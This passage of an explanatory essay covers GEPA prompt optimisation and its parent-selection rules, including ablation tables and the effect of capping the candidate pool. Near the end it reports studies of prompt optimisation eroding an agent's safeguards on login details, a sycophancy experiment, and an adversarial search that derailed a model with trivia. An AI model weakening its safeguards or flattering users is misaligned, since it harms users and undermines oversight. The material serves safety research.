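GEPA also gives no extra credit for rare combinations of cases. In the example of ten programs and four tests, it would pick each program 10% of the time, while lexicase selection picks each of the two programs with a rare combination 25% of the time.

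GEPA helps protect specialists by never removing prompts from its pool, so a prompt with a rare skill stays available even if it isn't selected for many rounds. In a small lexicase population, a specialist disappears after one generation without being selected.

### The ablation on four tasks

To measure the effect of parent selection, Agrawal and colleagues kept the rest of GEPA the same and replaced this step with two alternatives. One always extended the prompt with the best average. The other was *beam search*, which keeps the four prompts with the best averages. The model was Qwen3-8B, and the tasks were:

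- *HotpotQA*: answer questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles.
- *IFBench*: follow precise instructions about the output, such as mentioning a word at least three times. The test uses kinds of instruction that are absent from training.
- *HoVer*: find all the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim.
- *PUPA*: answer a user's private question with help from an outside model that the user doesn't trust. The system rewrites the question before sending it, and the score combines the quality of the answer with how little personal information leaks.

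| Parent selection | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | 42.33 | 36.90 | 35.33 | 80.82 | 48.84 | |
| Best average | 58.33 | 30.44 | 45.33 | 85.45 | 54.89 | +6.05 |
| Beam search | 57.33 | 36.39 | 41.00 | 81.08 | 53.95 | +5.11 |
| Best on individual tasks | 62.33 | 38.61 | 52.33 | 91.85 | 61.28 | +12.44 |

Selecting prompts by their scores on individual tasks did best on all four benchmarks. Always extending the prompt with the best average score tended to get stuck. In one search, this strategy found an improvement in the first round and spent the rest of the budget trying to refine it. On IFBench, its final prompt scored below the original.

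The ablation has no control that picks parents at random from the pool, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from selecting on individual tasks and how much from trying a wider range of parents. In the image-classifier experiments, random selection accounted for about a third of the improvement over ordinary training.

GEPA's searches were small. On PUPA it used 2,426 rollouts (runs of the system on one task), enough for at most 21 full passes over the benchmark's 111 validation tasks. Its budgets for the other three benchmarks ranged from 3,593 to 7,051 rollouts, while GRPO, which GEPA outperformed on all four, used 24,000. GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation.

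PUPA is the closest of these tasks to a safety problem, and its result is encouraging. But the score of 91.85 is an average over 221 test questions, so it doesn't show whether any serious leaks remained. Each question's score also combines answer quality with leakage, so a better answer can make up for a leaked detail. GEPA compares prompts on each question separately, but it uses this combined score to do so.

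A second version of GEPA can combine specialists by merging two prompt sets that share an ancestor but have improved different parts of the system. The merged set takes the changed part from each. With GPT-4.1 Mini, merging raised the average over six tasks from 65.22 to 66.36. With Qwen3-8B, it lowered the average from 54.85 to 52.40, mostly because the IFBench score fell by about ten points. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that merging started too early in the Qwen3-8B runs, before the search had produced good prompts that differed enough.

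### Where averages still decide

A rare case can influence which prompt GEPA extends, but GEPA uses average scores to admit new prompts to the pool and to choose the final one. A new prompt enters the pool only if it has a higher average than its parent on a batch of three training tasks. If 1% of the training tasks concern safety, about 97% of these batches contain none of them. With such a batch, GEPA would discard a rewrite that fixed a safety problem without improving any of the three tasks, and would accept one that broke a safety behaviour but raised the average. The parent stays in the pool, so the behaviour is not lost, but GEPA could still choose the broken version as the final prompt.

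GEPA does not use the separate scores when it chooses the final prompt. If the pool contains A and B from the thousand-case example, GEPA returns B, which fails every safety case. Keeping A in the pool therefore helps users only if it leads to a prompt like C or if the developer requires the returned prompt to pass a fixed list of safety cases.

### When almost no prompt dominates another

GEPA removes dominated prompts, but with many tasks there may be hardly any to remove. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mara Chain*, explain this with a simple model. Suppose each prompt passes each of $D$ tasks with probability $p$, independently. One prompt *weakly dominates* another if it does at least as well on every task. On a single task, this fails only if the first prompt fails and the second passes, which has probability $p(1-p)$. The probability that the first weakly dominates the second is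 therefore

$$[\,1 - p(1-p)\,]^D$$

| Tasks | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.0000006 | 0.009 |

With 50 tasks and a 50% pass rate, the chance is below one in a million, so almost every prompt stays eligible as a parent. Lyu and colleagues write that this chance falls below 1% with 20 or more tasks, but at 20 tasks that is true only for pass rates between about 30% and 70%.

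The model probably overstates the problem, because two prompts for the same language model tend to pass the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones. If they could differ on only ten of the 50 tasks, the chance at even odds would be 5.6%, the same as with ten tasks in total.

Random variation in a model's answers makes the problem worse, since two equally good prompts may both stay eligible only because each got lucky on a different task. Lucky passes also raise the number of tasks on which a prompt counts as best, so GEPA selects it more often.

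Lyu and colleagues propose capping the number of candidates kept at $N$. Their method first removes weakly dominated candidates and then, if more than $N$ remain, keeps the $N$ with the highest averages. They tested it with $N = 3$ on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks in simulated apps. The candidates were sets of written guidance and scripts for the agent. With the cap, the search reached a validation score of 0.79 after 2,356 rollouts, compared with 5,388 without it. The final agent completed 86.9% of the normal test tasks and 76.7% of the harder ones, compared with 83.3% and 73.6% without the cap.

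Both versions also included the paper's main idea of refining a rejected candidate for several steps instead of discarding it. This could help with rare cases too, because a partial fix often doesn't immediately raise the score.

The cap improved average results, but it removes the candidates that selection on individual tasks is supposed to protect. In the five-candidate table, a cap of three would keep p1, p2 and p4, which have the lowest mean errors, and delete p3 and p5, the only candidates with the best scores on c2 and c4. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Lyu and colleagues used a cap of one, so only the candidate with the best average survived. The resulting agent passed 71.9% of the tasks, 20 points more than the best rival. They did not run that search without the cap, so the result doesn't show whether a larger pool would have done better.

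Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *optimize_anything* that a large pool of eligible candidates did not hold back a search with 200 tasks, because candidates that lead on more tasks are selected more often. They did not test a cap, though, and this weighting distinguishes less between candidates as more of them tie for the best scores. A compromise would be to cap the pool but exempt any prompt that alone passes a known safety case, after repeating the run to check that the pass wasn't luck.

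### From prompts to code, agents and pictures

The *optimize_anything* software applies GEPA's approach to any text that a program can score, including code and whole agents. In its usual mode, it still returns the candidate with the best average. One such search raised an agent's score on unseen ARC-AGI visual puzzles from 32.5% to 89.5% and cost about $145.

A second mode returns the best candidate found for each task. Agrawal and colleagues used it to write fast graphics-processor code for 31 operations, and 87% of the programs were at least as fast as the standard versions. On ten of these operations, searching jointly did better than searching separately with the same budget per operation, because a trick found for one often helped with another. Joint search did slightly worse on packing circles into a square, where knowing the best arrangement for one number of circles is little help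 in finding the best for another.

This mode suits problems in which the developer knows each task in advance, which is rarely true of a chatbot.

The software can also treat separate criteria as the cases, which is close to selecting on individual rubric items. In one experiment, it evolved drawings while a model with vision rated one visual aspect at a time. For a pelican riding a bicycle, the score rose from 0.330 for an unoptimised drawing to 0.726, and all five human judges preferred the optimised images for every prompt. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of separate criteria, because it didn't include a search that used a single overall rating.

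Other systems from 2026 keep different parts of the idea:

- *KISS Sorcar* (2026), a programming assistant, rejects a new prompt if an earlier one already solves every example that it solves. It still returns the prompt that solves the most examples.
- *P^2O* (2026) combines GEPA with training of the model's weights. It keeps a set of prompts, typically 15 to 25, that together cover many hard problems, and uses all of them in training. This gives several specialists a way to influence a single model.
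- Yuan and Qian (2026), in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, select parents in GEPA's way but write new training tasks when the best average stops rising. The new tasks include variants of a failure and contrasting examples in which the obvious fix would be wrong. Across eight benchmarks, the method scored at least 4.92 points higher on average than the other prompt optimisers tested, one of which was GEPA.
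- Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSmith*, reject changes to an agent's written skills and tools if they break a validation test that the previous version passed.

Writing new tasks makes a failure that was rare in the original training set more likely to appear in a batch, which addresses a weakness in GEPA's acceptance step. This approach could also produce pairs of safety prompts like the earlier pair about paracetamol. But Yuan and Qian leave the validation set unchanged, so the extra tasks don't make a rare behaviour count for more in the final choice.

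SkillSmith's rule in effect rejects a new version if it fails any one test. This works well for software tools, which give the same output every time. A language model's answers vary, so the rule could reject almost every new version. If a model passes each of 50 tests 95% of the time, even an unchanged version would pass all of them in only about 8% of runs.

### Searches that include safety cases

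*Masked Erosion* (2026) examines whether automatically improving an agent's instructions removes their safeguards. In one experiment, unmodified GEPA rewrote instructions that included rules about which login details the agent could use. Three of the 27 validation tasks tested for harm, but the score counted only whether the agent completed the task. GEPA therefore received no information about harm, so scoring each task separately could not protect the safeguards.

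The damage was smaller than an automatic judge suggested. The judge flagged 17 rewrites, but the researchers read them and found that only two had relaxed a safeguard. Thirteen had replaced a rule with a stricter one. The judge also missed two harmful final versions, marking all their safeguards as intact.

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) gave GEPA a score that did measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On each of 1,000 training prompts, Qwen3-8B scored 1 if it matched a human's choice to endorse or not endorse the user's action, and 0 otherwise. GEPA ran about 8,000 evaluations without accepting a single rewrite. Any form of selection needs useful variation to help, so the selection rule could make no difference when the original prompt was the only candidate. Rewriting instructions may not be enough to change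 some of a model's behaviours.

Agrawal and colleagues also reversed GEPA's score to search for prompts that make a model fail. Adding trivia about honey and dolphins to the instructions reduced GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 76% to 10%. Most of its responses ended with the placeholder text from the formatting instructions instead of an answer. Developers could use such searches to find new test cases to add to the validation set.

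None of these experiments used lexicase selection. Geiger and colleagues describe it as underexplored in searches where a language model writes the new candidates. They consider it promising there because language models tend to produce similar outputs, which can make a search settle too early on mediocre candidates. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Parent Selection in Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2026), language models write the parent selection methods, but the candidates are formulas rather than prompts.

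A developer could compare GEPA's sampling step directly with lexicase selection by replacing one with the other. The replacement would require no extra model runs, because GEPA already stores every prompt's score on every validation task. The most informative test would use pass-or-fail tasks, where ties make the two selection rules differ most, and would report results on a few rare safety cases separately from the average.
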